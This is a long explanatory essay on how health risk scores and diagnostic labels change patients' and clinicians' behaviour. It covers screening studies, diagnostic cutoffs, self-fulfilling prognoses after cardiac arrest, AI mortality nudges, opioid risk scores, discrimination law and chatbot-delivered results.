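Raised amyloid is a worrying result with fewer proven ways to respond to it. Clark, Erickson and colleagues (2025), in *Health Behavior of Adults Without Cognitive Impairment After Receiving Amyloid-β PET Results*, gave scan results to 99 volunteers in Wisconsin aged 65 to 82, and 28 had raised amyloid. Each volunteer also had a counselling visit and set a personal goal for brain health.

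Seven months later, the volunteers said they were more likely to change their lifestyle than before the scan, whereas motivation had fallen in the Israeli study of 199 people. But the volunteers' reported exercise, diet, social life, sleep and efforts to reduce stress had not changed significantly. Eighty-three said they had made progress on their goal, with no difference between people with and without raised amyloid. General questionnaires may miss progress on a goal as specific as joining a choir, or people may overestimate their progress.

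The only significant change was that people spent less time on mentally stimulating activities. The drop was similar whatever the scan had shown, and some volunteers had answered the first questionnaire during the pandemic, when they may have had more time for reading and puzzles. People with raised amyloid also reported worse sleep at follow-up than people without it (p = 0.03), which could be a sign of lingering worry. Clark and colleagues told everyone their result, so they can't show how either measure would have changed without disclosure.

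### Steelworkers who learned they had high blood pressure

The classic evidence of harm comes from a Canadian steel company in the 1970s. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, yet men who had it took 5.2 more days off work a year after a screening programme than before it, a rise of 80%, according to *Increased absenteeism from work after detection and labeling of hypertensive patients* (1978). Absence in the general workforce rose by 9% over the same period. The standard error of the 5.2-day increase was 2.3 days, so the 95% interval runs from under one day to nearly ten.

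Absence rose most among men who had not known their blood pressure was high. Their later absence did not depend on how high their pressure was, whether they started treatment or how well the treatment worked. If illness or side effects had kept them at home, at least one of these should have made a difference. Absence was also higher among men who did not take their tablets as prescribed. Perhaps they had accepted that they were ill without accepting the treatment, but men who skip tablets may also be more likely to miss work anyway.

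*Effects of labelling on income, work and social function among hypertensive employees* (Johnston, Gibson and colleagues, 1984) followed 230 of a company's hypertensive men for five years, alongside 230 matched men with normal blood pressure. The hypertensive men's absence through illness stayed high for four years. In the fifth year they earned an average of 1,093 Canadian dollars less than the matched men, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before the screening. Both groups reported similar physical ability and psychological wellbeing.

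The lost income is weaker evidence of a labelling effect than the rise in absence. Men who knew about their high blood pressure before the screening also lost income, so the news can't be the whole cause. The programme may have changed how the company saw these men, or over five years high blood pressure may have caused health problems that the questionnaires missed. The rise in absence among men who first learned of their high blood pressure from the screening is still the best evidence in this literature that an accurate result with an available treatment can make people behave as if they were ill.

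### Either side of a diagnostic line

Doctors diagnose diabetes when HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, reaches 6.5%. A person at 6.5% is hardly sicker than one at 6.4%, but only the first gets the diagnosis. Economists compare people just above and just below cutoffs like this one to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the disease.

*What Difference Does a Diagnosis Make?* (Alalouf, Miller and Wherry, 2021) used records from a large American insurer to study people near the diagnostic cutoff for diabetes. A diagnosis at the cutoff led to about $1,097 a year in extra spending on drugs and diabetes care, which lasted for all six years of the study. Blood sugar improved in the first year, but the improvement then disappeared. People did not report eating better, exercising more, drinking less or smoking less. More of them received diagnoses of eye,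 nerve and kidney complications, probably because their doctors checked more carefully.

In this study the label changed doctors' behaviour much more than patients', and studies in other countries show a similar pattern. *False Alarm?* (Iizuka, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2017) found that diabetes warnings at Japanese health check-ups led to more medical care but did not improve the general population's health. Alalouf and colleagues describe a Korean screening programme in which people just above the high-risk line were more likely to take diabetes medication and lost some weight, but the weight loss faded within three or four years.

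Some labels do change behaviour. Alalouf and colleagues cite a study in China in which people just above the line for high blood pressure ate less fat after their diagnosis. They also cite a study in New York, where schools sent home report cards on body weight. Girls just above the "overweight" line gained slightly more weight over the next year than girls just below it. This is the clearest case of a label worsening what it was meant to improve.

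In *The Labour Market and Health Effects of a Diabetes Warning*, Annibali, Bergemann and Alessie (2025) studied volunteers in a Dutch health survey who received a written warning if their blood sugar was above a set level. Women aged 28 to 40 just above that level were 10 percentage points less likely than those just below it to say they were in very good health, but about 8 points more likely to have a job. Their weight and blood sugar did not change significantly. Annibali and colleagues think the letter made these women judge their health more harshly, without any new illness.

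The steelworkers took more time off after their warning, while the young Dutch women worked more after theirs, so a warning doesn't affect work in the same way for everyone. The Dutch results also come from many comparisons across sex, age, education and time, some of which would look striking by chance. For example, employment among older men with less education fell by nearly 5 percentage points in the long run.

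A diagnosis may also affect mood. According to *Sick and depressed?*, patients just above the diagnostic cutoff for diabetes were more likely to have a diagnosis of depression than patients just below it. The estimated difference shrank when the researchers adjusted for existing illnesses, an adjustment that should have little effect if the two groups are alike. Patients with diabetes also see their doctors more often, which gives them more chances to be diagnosed with depression.

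*The borderline effect for diabetes* (Aungle and Langer, 2024) makes the boldest claim, that the label "prediabetes" may be self-fulfilling because it helps to cause diabetes. The study used the records of 8,096 patients at a Boston hospital, where a first HbA1c of 5.6% counted as normal and 5.7% as prediabetic.

| First HbA1c | Label | Patients | Later developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | Normal | 2,037 | 2.5% |
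| 5.6% | Normal | 2,042 | 2.9% |
| 5.7% | Prediabetic | 1,942 | 4.1% |
| 5.8% | Prediabetic | 1,738 | 5.7% |

Diabetes risk rises by 1.2 percentage points between blood sugar readings of 5.6% and 5.7%, where the label changes to prediabetic, and this difference just reaches statistical significance. But it rises by 1.6 points between 5.7% and 5.8%, where the label stays the same. This pattern looks like a risk that increases faster as blood sugar rises. Doctors may also retest people labelled prediabetic more often and so find more diabetes. Aungle and Langer checked 466 patients from before the label existed and found no significant differences, but a group that small would probably include fewer than 20 cases of diabetes, too few to show a difference of this size.

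### Where a treatment exists

Results are better when a score leads to treatment with an effective drug. In Japan, Iizuka and colleagues found that the health of high-risk people improved after a warning, by enough to justify the cost of their extra care. The most likely reason is that high-risk people have more to gain from the same visit to a doctor.

The best-known heart trial, MI-GENES, randomly assigned American adults at intermediate risk of coronary heart disease to receive either a conventional risk estimate or one that included their genetic risk. According to *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a 2026 review, people who received the genetic estimate had lower LDL cholesterol (the kind that clogs arteries) after six months and were more likely to have started a statin, a drug that lowers it. According to the same review, a ten-year follow-up, *Effect of disclosing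 a polygenic risk score for coronary heart disease* (Naderian, Hamed and colleagues, 2024), also suggested fewer major cardiovascular events in this group.

The Finnish website and MI-GENES both added genetic information to an ordinary risk estimate, but only MI-GENES had a measurable effect. This may be because MI-GENES measured statin use, which requires one conversation with a doctor and a daily tablet, while exercising more requires effort every week. But adding a genetic score did not reliably have an effect even in clinics. In *Impact of a Genetic Risk Score for Coronary Artery Disease*, a pilot trial that 65 people completed, LDL cholesterol fell by 13 mg/dl with a genetic score and 9 mg/dl without it, a difference that was not significant. People with higher genetic scores did lose a little more weight and exercise a little more.

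A score can also change what doctors do without changing patients' behaviour. In the British HEART study, 836 people aged 45 to 64 had a polygenic test added to a routine health check. Their general practitioners said they would manage 13% of them differently, for example by prescribing a drug to lower cholesterol (BioNews, *Heart disease polygenic risk scores could be used by GPs*). These were intentions, which are weaker evidence than actual prescriptions. EMJ's *Polygenic Risk Score Improves CAD Risk Assessment* (2026) reports preliminary findings from another ongoing study, which link genetic disclosure to lower cholesterol and less smoking. If the smoking result holds up in a randomised comparison, it would conflict with the earlier trials.

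Pictures may persuade people better than percentages. French and colleagues found images the most promising kind of risk information in their nine reviews, though the effects were inconsistent. A picture of fatty deposits in someone's own artery shows damage that has already happened, so it is harder to dismiss as a statistic about other people. But doctors see the pictures too. In one American study that appears in *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention*, Korcarz and colleagues scanned the neck arteries of 263 people and recorded the patients' motivation and the doctors' treatment plans before and after the scan. The study had no comparison group of people who weren't scanned.

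In the NOTIFY-1 trial, a deep-learning system searched old chest scans for calcium in the arteries of the heart, a sign of disease, and the researchers told both patients and their clinicians what it found. Telling both is sensible care, but it means any extra statin prescriptions could have come from worried patients asking for treatment or from doctors who would have prescribed statins anyway once they knew.

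How much a prescription helps depends on who gets it. The 2026 review describes an analysis of 48,421 people in which statins cut the risk of coronary events by 13% in people with low genetic risk, 29% in the middle group and 48% in people with high genetic risk. Suppose a score leads 200 people to start a statin, each with a 10% risk of a heart attack over ten years. If those reductions hold for the whole period, the drug prevents about ten of the 20 expected heart attacks if everyone has high genetic risk, but only about three if everyone has low genetic risk. *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* describes an Estonian trial with 2,700 people that will test whether giving statins to people with high polygenic scores prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths over five years.

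### Which scores are likely to do harm through behaviour?

A high score is likely to help when the person can get an effective treatment by making one decision with a doctor's agreement. When the only response is to change long-standing habits, most people seem to carry on as before, so both the hoped-for benefit and the feared fatalism are small on average. The evidence for fatalism is poor, since researchers who looked for it in trials of smoking, diet and exercise have not found people with bad results doing clearly worse than people with good ones.

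Harm is more likely when a label leads people to think of themselves as ill and they can do little about it. The steelworkers had a treatment available, but their absence from work rose whether or not they started it. A daily score on a watch could have the same effect if the wearer starts cancelling plans on days with a bad score, though no trial has shown this.

Low scores may be more dangerous than high ones, because more people receive them and because those people can usually skip something that would help them, such as quitting smoking, taking a statin or getting a mammogram. If a million women received an average score from Clairity's model, which corresponds to a five-year breast cancer rate of 1.3%, and one in twenty stopped going for screening, about 650 of those 50,000 women would develop breast cancer within five years, with no routine mammogram to catch it early.

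## Can doctors, insurers and employers make a prediction come true?

A low risk score can harm a woman who sees it and skips her mammogram, but scores can also harm people who never see them. If a doctor reads that a patient will probably die within months and therefore withholds a treatment that would have helped, the patient may die sooner, whatever they knew or felt, and the forecast will then count as correct.

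Doctors made forecasts like this long before AI. But an AI model can give the same forecast to thousands of doctors at once, and its developers can later retrain it on the deaths that followed.

### A rule that treats the wrong patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out mathematically when acting on a prediction can make it come true. They imagine a hospital that used to treat either all patients with some condition or none of them. The hospital then starts using a model that estimates each patient's chance of an outcome, and treats only patients whose estimate is above a threshold.

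Doctors already use predictions to decide whom to treat. They give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high risk of a heart attack. But when a treatment is scarce, like ventilators in a pandemic, or hard on the body, they may reserve it for people with the best prospects. They use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid giving aggressive treatment to patients with a poor outlook, because they expect it to be futile.

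Van Amsterdam and colleagues say a model harms a group of patients if their average outcome is worse under the new rule than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after the hospital starts using it as before. This definition is looser than the usual one because it includes models that change nothing.

One example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, since people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

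Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones each year. When it treated everyone, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second were alive after six months, and the model correctly learned to predict 70% and 50%. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. Radiotherapy had not helped the patients with slow-growing tumours, but 20 of the 50 survivors with fast-growing tumours would have died without it. The records could not show this because the hospital had treated everyone.

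| | Treat everyone | Treat only if predicted survival is above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, all patients | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die each year under the new rule, yet the model's AUC goes up. AUC measures only how well the model separates survivors from people who die, and the rule widened the gap between the groups by harming patients who were already doing badly. In simulations with treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful rules that raised AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming unusually large treatment effects.

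### Why a good model can look worse

A calibration check would do better than AUC here, because it would show that only 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived when the model had predicted 50%. But the usual remedy for a model that has drifted is to retrain it on new records. The model would then predict 30%, giving it perfect calibration as well as a higher AUC. Doctors would be more confident about withholding radiotherapy from these patients, and since none of them would receive it, later records would contain no evidence that it helps them.

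Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their set-up, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has made no difference to outcomes. Basing treatment on the model either left each group's treatment unchanged or changed it only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. This result is hard to reconcile with the FDA's requirement that makers of mammogram software provide evidence of calibration. If high-scoring women take preventive drugs and the drugs work, fewer of them will develop cancer than the model predicted, and its calibration should get worse.

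AUC can also fall because treatment works. Suppose 100 people have a 20% risk of a heart attack, 100 have a 5% risk, and doctors give statins only to the first group, lowering its risk to 12%. Eight people avoid a heart attack, but the model's AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.61. A hospital that monitored only AUC might stop using a model that was preventing heart attacks.

Most of the scores in the earlier sections lead to extra care for people with a bad result. If that care works, it makes the forecast less accurate. Such a forecast can therefore be both harmful and self-fulfilling only if the extra care hurts some of the people who get it. The danger is much greater when a bad forecast leads to less care.

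The proofs cover only a simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated everyone or no one, and nothing else changes when the model arrives. But Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models learn from data in which some patients had received the treatment the model is supposed to guide. A patient may therefore get a low risk score only because doctors treated most earlier patients like them. If a doctor then withholds the treatment because the score is low, the patient's risk is no longer low.

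### Life support after a cardiac arrest

The best-studied real case involves people who remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors test the patients' reflexes, brain activity and blood to judge how badly the lack of oxygen has damaged the brain. If the outlook is poor, doctors and relatives often agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes an imaginary 62-year-old patient, Hans, whose family makes this decision for good reasons. Because Hans dies after life support is withdrawn, nobody can find out whether his prognosis was wrong.

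Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often this happens. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre in Pittsburgh, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died before their prognosis could be tested. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited their care too. From the outcomes alone, the share of all patients who could have recovered might be anywhere from 26% to 86%.

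The researchers therefore asked 38 international specialists to review the uncertain cases in groups of three or four. Each specialist independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one specialist agreed | Every specialist agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
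| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

Elmer and colleagues conclude that most of these patients had some potential to recover, but that conclusion relies on a 1% threshold and on the most hopeful specialist in each group. If the 227 patients on whom everyone agreed had an average chance of 5%, about 11 of them would have lived. But the specialists may have been too pessimistic. They knew that these patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support and never see what would have happened otherwise. They did give at least a 25% chance to each of 30 patients who had in fact recovered, though obvious recoveries are easier to spot than borderline ones.

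The timing is more worrying than the ratings. Half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake up, and a quarter took more than 91. But a quarter of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological outlook happened within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest. Some of those patients no doubt had catastrophic injuries, but many of the eventual survivors were also still unconscious at that point.

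The best evidence that a poor prognosis can be accurate without doctors making it come true comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and were kept on life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well, but none of them was among the 16 patients who had bad results on two or more of the recommended tests in the second week. With only 16 such patients, the true share who would recover well could be as high as one in five. But Goetze and colleagues also cite a Korean registry and an Italian study, both from settings where withdrawal of life support had little or no influence, in which no patient with a good outcome had bad results on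 any recommended pair of tests.

Single early tests were less reliable. Among patients who went on to recover, 18% had failed their first reflex test and 10% had a very bad first recording of brain activity. On the last tests within two weeks, these figures were 3% and zero. Fewer than a quarter of the patients who did poorly had bad results on two or more tests, so doctors have to decide about most patients without that level of certainty.

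Goetze and colleagues also checked 39 patients whom they had left out because doctors withdrew life support early. Their test results were as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did poorly despite continued care. A model built on the 101 patients predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data. It predicted only a 20% chance for one 36-year-old, but that patient also had serious illness elsewhere in the body, which may explain the decision to withdraw life support. The treating teams saw all the test results, so a bad result could still have influenced later care in subtler ways.

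Early withdrawal of life support is well documented, and some patients have probably died because of it, but nobody knows how many. Self-fulfilling forecasts seem most likely when doctors decide in the first few days on the basis of one bad test, and much less likely when several tests agree in the second week.

An AI model trained on Pittsburgh's records would count all 867 deaths after withdrawal of life support as unavoidable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. That would help, but it has a similar problem to dropping those patients altogether, which Elmer and colleagues note leaves an unrepresentative group because doctors chose whom to keep treating. Records from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support would be a better source.

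### Death forecasts for cancer doctors

Some hospitals already send doctors AI estimates of which patients are likely to die soon, in the hope that the doctors will ask those patients what they want. Most people with cancer die without such a conversation. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (2020), by Manz, Parikh and colleagues, first described a trial in which groups of cancer clinicians switched at different times from ordinary practice to a system that combined the estimates with prompts to have the conversation.

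The longer follow-up, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, covers 20,506 patients. Clinicians had serious illness conversations at 13.5% of visits by high-risk patients, up from 3.4%. The share of patients who received cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* gives an adjusted odds ratio of 2.62 for the conversations. That ratio would raise a starting rate of 3.4% to about 8%, so some of the increase may have come from other differences between the two periods, such as a general trend.

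These changes look more like benefits than harms. Many people would rather avoid the side effects of a drug that won't help them, and the conversations tend to improve patients' mood. However, the fall in drug use doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. Suppose the model wrongly flagged a patient who would have lived another year on treatment, and after the conversation the patient stopped treatment and died within weeks. The trial would count that patient as one more person who avoided cancer drugs at the end of life. Detecting this harm would require comparing how long patients lived, especially those who were wrongly flagged. The harm is hypothetical for now, and nothing in the trial particularly suggests that it happened.

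The prompts may also have mattered more than the forecasts. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues showed clinicians patient descriptions with and without an AI prognosis. The AI made the clinicians' estimates more accurate but did not change whether they would refer patients to palliative care or start planning for the end of life. Prompts have had mixed results, though. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a trial with 4,450 patients, prompting both clinicians and patients increased the rate of recorded conversations only marginally.

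Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) found in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* that clinicians gave more weight to a prognosis from an algorithm than to one from a clinician in a different profession. A wrong forecast may therefore shift a doctor's beliefs, even if it changes their decisions less.

Showing risk scores to clinicians may also reduce deaths. The same systematic review includes an American study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia in which the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with an AI decision tool, and 17% more patients went straight home. Results for the 15 predictive and decision-support tools in the review were mixed, and tools built into hospital routines did better than those that only sent alerts.

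These systems inform the clinician but not the patient, so any effect must come through what the clinician does or says. In NOTIFY-1, by contrast, patients also learned their results.

### Opioid risk scores

A score can also lead a doctor to refuse a drug that a patient wants. NarxCare, made by the American company Bamboo Health, scores people on their supposed risk of misusing prescription drugs. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a patient named Amirault whose doctors had refused her the opioid Percocet, which gives her some relief. Nobody had mentioned a score to her, but she later became convinced that one had counted against her. She suspects that "being sick and having a bunch of surgeries and different doctors" raised it.

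A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a woman called Kathryn, whose medical practice dropped her after NarxCare gave her a high score. Apart from her physician there, she saw only a psychiatrist. She took a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for post-traumatic stress disorder, and combining benzodiazepines with opioids is a known risk factor for overdose. A doctor might reasonably worry about that combination, but losing her doctor would not make it safer.

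The refusals in these accounts are real, and in Kathryn's case the score seems to have played a part. Individual stories can't show how often this happens, or what the doctors would have done without a score. KFF Health News reports that database tracking of prescriptions, which is broader than NarxCare, has coincided with a fall in opioid prescribing, but that the evidence that it curbs the overdose epidemic is mixed.

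These scores could become self-fulfilling in two ways. If a doctor drops a patient because of a high score, the patient has to find another doctor, which will raise the score again if it counts the number of doctors, as Amirault believes. More seriously, a patient in pain might turn to illegal drugs and overdose, which would make the high score look right. This second possibility is plausible but unconfirmed. To confirm it, researchers would have to compare overdoses among similar patients whose doctors did and did not see a score.

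Some of these scores also miss most of the people they are meant to find. Researchers compared the opioid risk score from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, with what happened to more than 700,000 patients, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*. Of these patients, 2,362 had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and Epic's system had flagged only 185 of them, or 8%, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*. The system was right about 99.7% of the patients it called low-risk, but a system that called everyone low-risk would have done about as well, because only about 0.3% of all the patients had either outcome.

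Bamboo Health cites a study in its favour of 1,523 people picking up opioids at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. Researchers compared the score with other signs of risky use and concluded that it was a useful first screen. But the study missed people whose doctors had refused them opioids, the group in which this kind of harm would occur. A score can also match other signs of risk without improving anyone's health when doctors use it.

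### Insurance and work

An insurer or employer can't make a tumour grow, but losing health cover can delay treatment, and losing a job can mean losing both income and cover.

The main US law against this is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, and it bars employers with at least 15 staff from using it to hire, fire or promote. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Of these, someone who has just learned they carry APOE ε4 has most reason to buy long-term care insurance, because it pays for help with daily living, but the Act does not stop the insurer from asking about the result.

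Most AI risk scores probably fall outside the Act. It protects genetic test results and family medical history, so it should cover a polygenic score. It probably doesn't cover a score from a mammogram, an amyloid scan or a watch, because these reveal no gene variant. A breast cancer model that combines a mammogram with family history is harder to classify, because the Act protects only one of its inputs.

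Other laws offer some protection. The Affordable Care Act stops most health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their health. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers whom an employer wrongly treats as disabled, but several federal appeals courts have ruled that this does not cover an illness the worker might develop later. An employer who rejected a healthy applicant because of a predicted heart attack might therefore break neither this law nor the law against genetic discrimination.

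It is unclear how often insurers or employers would act on such scores. In the labelling studies, the closest thing to evidence is the steelworkers' lost income, which may have had other causes. It is better documented that many people expect to be disadvantaged.

*How reactions to a brain scan result differ for adults* (Stites, Largent and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2019 experiment in which 1,055 Black and 1,451 White American adults read a story about a patient who visits a memory clinic with an adult daughter. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that a brain scan for signs of Alzheimer's disease was positive, and half read that it was negative. The story also varied the patient's symptoms, in a balanced way, from none to moderate dementia. Participants rated how much the patient should worry about discrimination by insurers or employers, and about being shut out of voting and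 medical decisions.

A positive scan made participants expect more discrimination against the patient. The odds of giving a higher rating were 2.6 times as high with a positive scan as with a negative one among Black participants (95% interval 2.19 to 3.16) and 2.1 times as high among White participants (1.72 to 2.64), a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups also expected others to pity the patient more. Only Black participants expected significantly more disgust and social avoidance, but these differences between the groups could also be chance.

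Black participants expected more discrimination than White participants whatever the scan showed (odds ratio 1.43 after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and education). That expectation might help explain why Black volunteers in St. Louis were more likely to decline their Alzheimer's results, though the two studies had very different participants. Stites and colleagues' participants had average ages of 39 and 48, and only 34% of invited Black adults and 63% of invited White adults took part.

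The experiment measured what members of the public think a patient should worry about, not how insurers and employers behave. Random assignment does establish that the scan result changed those beliefs. The beliefs could cause harm even if no insurer ever refused anyone. Someone who expects discrimination may avoid a useful test, or ask a clinic to keep the result out of their file, so that a doctor who sees them years later for memory trouble would not know the result.

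## Does it matter that an AI system produces or explains the score?

Nearly all the harms described so far could also follow from a score that a doctor worked out by hand or a gene test that a counsellor explained. But an AI system can score a person for hundreds of diseases at once and send the results to a phone with no clinician involved. The person may know that the score came from an AI, and a chatbot may write the explanation. A large randomised trial has now tested delivery without a clinician, but the worry about chatbots rests mostly on argument.

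### How many alarms would one person get?

Suppose an AI system scores everyone for 1,000 diseases and, for each disease, sends an alarm to the 1% of people at highest risk. The average person then gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 alarms. Delphi-2M forecasts 1,256 diagnoses, so the same rule would give its users an average of about 12.6 alarms.

The average is ten alarms per person however the diseases are related, but how the alarms are distributed depends on that relationship. If the scores were unrelated, almost everyone would get several alarms, and only about one person in 23,000 would get none. If the scores all rose and fell together, one person in 100 would get all 1,000 alarms and the other 99 would get none.

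Real diseases fall between these extremes, because age, smoking and weight raise the risk of many diseases. The table uses a simple model in which each score combines a factor shared by all the diseases with a factor specific to that disease. Both factors follow bell curves.

| Correlation between any two scores | People with no alarms | Alarms for the person in the middle | Alarms for the most-flagged 5% |
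|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 23,000 | 10 | 16 or more |
| 0.1 | 4% | 7 | about 30 or more |
| 0.3 | 27% | 3 | about 45 or more |

Because the risks are correlated, some people get few alarms and others get many. Someone with 45 alarms probably has a few underlying problems, such as smoking or poor kidney function, that each set off alarms for many diseases. A smoker would learn more from one message about smoking than from 30 alarms about its possible consequences.

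Most of the flagged diseases would also never develop. Someone with alarms for ten unrelated diseases, each with a 2% chance of occurring in the next ten years, would have about a four in five chance of getting none of them in that time. The odds are even better for young people if the system compares them with others their age, because a 25-year-old can be in the top 1% of risk for a disease that almost nobody has at 25. If the usual risk is 1 in 10,000 and flagged people have ten times that risk, 999 of every 1,000 of them will not get the disease.

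These numbers come from an invented rule, not a count of the alarms any product sends. A company could cut the average to one alarm per person by flagging only the top 0.1%, but it would then miss more people who later fall ill.

It is also unclear how harm grows with the number of alarms. If each alarm had a 1% chance of causing lasting distress, independently of the others, ten alarms would cause it in nearly 10% of people. But people may stop paying attention after the third or fourth alarm, so the harm would level off, though they might then ignore the one that mattered. Or ten alarms together might persuade someone that they are generally unwell, when no single alarm would have. The steelworkers who took more time off had learned of only one condition, so their absences don't show how the effects of several alarms combine.

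### Does an AI label change what people expect?

People might take a bad score from an AI system more seriously because they think a computer has no reason to exaggerate, or less seriously because they think it doesn't know them. Clinicians forecasting imminent death gave more weight to an algorithm than to a clinician from another profession, but patients reading their own scores may react differently.

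Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to produce both a placebo and a nocebo effect with an AI system that didn't exist. In a laboratory, 66 people saw a letter flash on a screen for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. About half had read that the AI improved performance and reduced stress. The rest had read that it was unreliable and had made both worse. Everyone did the task once with the AI supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress level, and once with it supposedly switched off.

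The negative description did not produce a nocebo effect. Whichever description they had read, people thought the AI helped, and on average they estimated 142 correct answers out of 200 with it and 130 without it. When they thought it was on, they answered 7 milliseconds faster and got 90.1% correct, against 89.4% when they thought it was off. That is a gain of one or two correct answers, compared with the 12 they estimated. The description made no difference to skin conductance, a sign of stress.

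Kloft and colleagues then repeated the expectations part of the study online with 90 people, all of whom read the negative description. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Even these people expected to work faster and do somewhat better overall with the AI, though they no longer expected to give more correct answers.

A nocebo effect requires low expectations, and the negative description of the AI barely lowered them. The experiments therefore show that it is hard to make people pessimistic about AI, but not what happens to people who are pessimistic. Only 27 of the 64 people in the laboratory analysis fully believed that an AI was adjusting the task. The speed-up was about as large in people who doubted this, which would be surprising if belief caused it.

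The letter task is very different from receiving a health risk score, since the bad description was about the AI, whereas a bad score is about the person reading it. If people stay confident in AI even after being told plainly that the system is unreliable, a line under the score such as "this estimate may be wrong" may do little to soften bad news. An AI label would then be more of a danger with a frightening score, but this is an inference from the letter task.

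Fuller warnings seem to lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of chatbots. Each card gave an example of a bad health answer and explained what was wrong. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with answers from ChatGPT. People who saw the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the disclaimer. Cards specifically about health lowered trust more than general ones.

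People's average confidence about when to rely on a chatbot was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence rose after the cards among people who knew more about AI and fell among people who dislike thinking through problems. For many people, then, the warning made chatbots less appealing without helping them tell a good answer from a bad one.

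The cards' effects also varied by use. They made chatbots less appealing relative to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but not for emotional companionship, where people preferred chatbots whatever they had read. This could matter after a bad score, when a frightened person may return to the chatbot for comfort rather than facts. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes a few minutes after people read the cards and gave no one a personal score, so the study can't show whether lower trust makes bad news easier to bear.

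### Getting a result without a clinician

The reassuring trials of disclosing Alzheimer's results all gave people a counsellor or another trained person to talk to. The eSMARTER trial removed that person to test whether disclosure was still safe. Its researchers asked this because there are too few genetic counsellors and dementia specialists, and because an American law, the 21st Century Cures Act, requires most medical test results to reach patients immediately. As a result, many patients can read a result online before anyone has explained it.

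*Evaluation of Self‐Mediated Alternatives for Risk Testing Education and Return of Results* describes a trial that enrolled people aged 60 to 80 who had already had an APOE test but did not know the result. The researchers randomly assigned them to a video call with a healthcare provider or to a digital platform they used on their own. Those assigned to the platform could choose a web page or a chatbot. Erickson's *Randomized Study of Methods for Returning APOE and pTau-217 Results* reports that 439 people learned their APOE result from the platform and 219 from a clinician.

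The results appeared in JAMA Neurology on 18 November 2026. Хусаинов (2026), in *Генетический риск болезни Альцгеймера узнали онлайн — и тревожились не больше*, a Russian medical news report, says that the platform was no worse than the video call for anxiety, distress about the result or knowledge of the disease at one week, six weeks and six months. Nine in ten participants went through the educational material first, and only two asked to speak to a genetic counsellor. However, participants were more satisfied with the video call.

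This is good evidence that a well-prepared web page can stand in for a counsellor, at least for people like these volunteers. Two-thirds of them carried ε4, including 65 with two copies, so the result isn't due to most of them getting good news. But as in CONNECT4, everyone learned their genotype, so the trial can't show how much harm disclosure itself caused.

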